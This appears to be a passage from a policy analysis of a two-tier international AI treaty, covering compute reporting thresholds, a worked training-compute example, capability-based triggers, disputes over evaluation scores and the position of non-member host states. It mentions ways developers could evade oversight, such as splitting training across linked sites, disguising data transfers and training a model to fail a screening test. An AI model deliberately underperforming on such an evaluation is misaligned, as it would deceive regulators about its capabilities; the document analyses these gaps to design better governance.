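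Leaving the safety agreement should not end a state's membership of the baseline agreement. If safety members had to belong to the baseline agreement, leaving it would end both memberships. A state should still have to protect other countries' reports after it leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty is a precedent for this kind of lasting duty, because it continues to apply to existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws.

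### An illustrative pair of agreements

Suppose the baseline agreement covers every site with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, and the safety duties start when a training run uses 10²⁶ FLOP. These numbers are invented for illustration. A developer rents all 100,000 H100s in Hostland's data centre for 100 days and achieves 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The run would cross the safety threshold after about 29 days. If the duties began only then, the developer would have trained for that time without the required security. The duties should therefore apply from the start of any run that the developer expects to exceed the threshold. The next table compares this run with three others, all lasting 100 days at the same utilisation.

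| Chips used | Training compute | Covered by the baseline agreement? | Do safety duties apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at one site | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| 20,000 at one site | 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | No |
| 900 at one site | 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |
| 45,000 across 50 linked sites | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Depends on the definition of a site | Yes, but evaluators may not know about the run |

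A single site just below the reporting threshold poses little risk, because 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Fifty linked sites could do it in about two months at the same utilisation, although slow connections would probably lower that utilisation. MIRI's draft addresses this by treating chips in different places as one cluster if they work together on the same task. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that internet providers could detect such clusters by looking for suspicious data transfers, but skilled developers might disguise them. Governments could also lower the reporting threshold, but they would then have to inspect many more small sites.

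*The Closing Window* points out that a compute threshold also works only if models trained below it are not dangerous. The run on 20,000 chips could violate that condition. If algorithms became three times as efficient in the agreement's first year, the same run a year later would produce a model that would take about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. The run would be visible under the baseline agreement, but nobody would have to test the model. Its developer might also have trained it on a larger model's answers, which can transfer some of the larger model's abilities without a comparable training run.

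The drafters could try to improve the compute measure by including inference compute, which a model uses when it answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding the logarithms of training and inference compute, each multiplied by its own coefficient. If the coefficients were equal, a model with a tenth of the training compute would reach the same score by using ten times as much inference compute. However, users may choose how much inference compute to use after the model's release, when it is too late to protect the model's weights. *Beyond Training* adds that the compute needed for highly capable inference also falls as algorithms improve, so a threshold based on this measure would become outdated too.

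### A capability trigger and the dispute it would create

The parties could add a trigger based on what a model can do. The safety duties would apply above 10²⁶ FLOP, or if a smaller model showed a listed capability, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks by itself. AI companies already use similar rules, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments" because a company promises a specific response if a model reaches a predefined capability level.

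Evaluators cannot know whether a small model meets this condition without testing it. The agreement could therefore require a short screening test for every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a full evaluation for those that reached a set score. The screening would cover the model from the 20,000-chip run, which would otherwise go untested. Models below the screening threshold would still go untested unless the parties lowered it.

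The new dispute would be over the model's test score. Suppose a model triggers the duties if it completes at least half of a set of simulated cyberattacks. The institute in its home country gives it basic tools and records 45%. A foreign institute gives it better tools and more attempts, and records 55%. If the higher score counts, a rival government can impose duties on a foreign developer by testing its model more intensively. If the home institute's score counts, a government can protect its own developer by testing lightly.

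A common protocol for tools, time and the number of attempts would reduce this problem. But a detailed public protocol would help developers train a model to fail the screening test, while a secret one would prevent them from challenging the result. Finke finds capability limits attractive because they could target the danger directly and might never need relaxing, but he acknowledges that nobody has specified capability levels well enough to withstand deliberate evasion.

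The compute threshold would still be useful because it would let the security rules apply from the first day of training. Using both triggers would catch more of the dangerous models, but governments would have to accept some disputed results.

### If Hostland joins only the baseline agreement

Suppose Hostland has joined only the baseline agreement when the developer rents its 100,000 chips. Hostland must report the run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but need not have the model tested. It can vote on the 1,000-chip reporting threshold and on how to convert new chips, but not on the safety threshold.

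If the developer's home state belongs to the safety agreement, that state should be responsible for the test wherever the chips are. The agreement would have to say this explicitly, because if the duty covered only training on a member's own territory, developers could avoid testing by renting chips in Hostland. The home state could order the company to give evaluators access. Hostland would need to cooperate only if the evaluators wanted to enter the data centre.

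If the home state has also stayed out of the safety agreement, nobody has to test the model. The safety agreement's members would know about the run from Hostland's report, provided the baseline agreement allowed the secretariat to share it. They might then put pressure on the foreign cloud company that owns the data centre. If that company came from a member state, its government could forbid it from renting out chips for large runs that no evaluator would examine.

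Hostland could reasonably object that the others had used its report to impose an agreement it never joined. If many hosts expected the same treatment, some might refuse to report. A milder rule would give the host 30 days to explain which tests, if any, the developer had carried out, without requiring new ones. The safety members could still restrict their own cloud companies, but they should announce that policy before Hostland ratifies the baseline agreement, so that its government knows the possible consequences of reporting.
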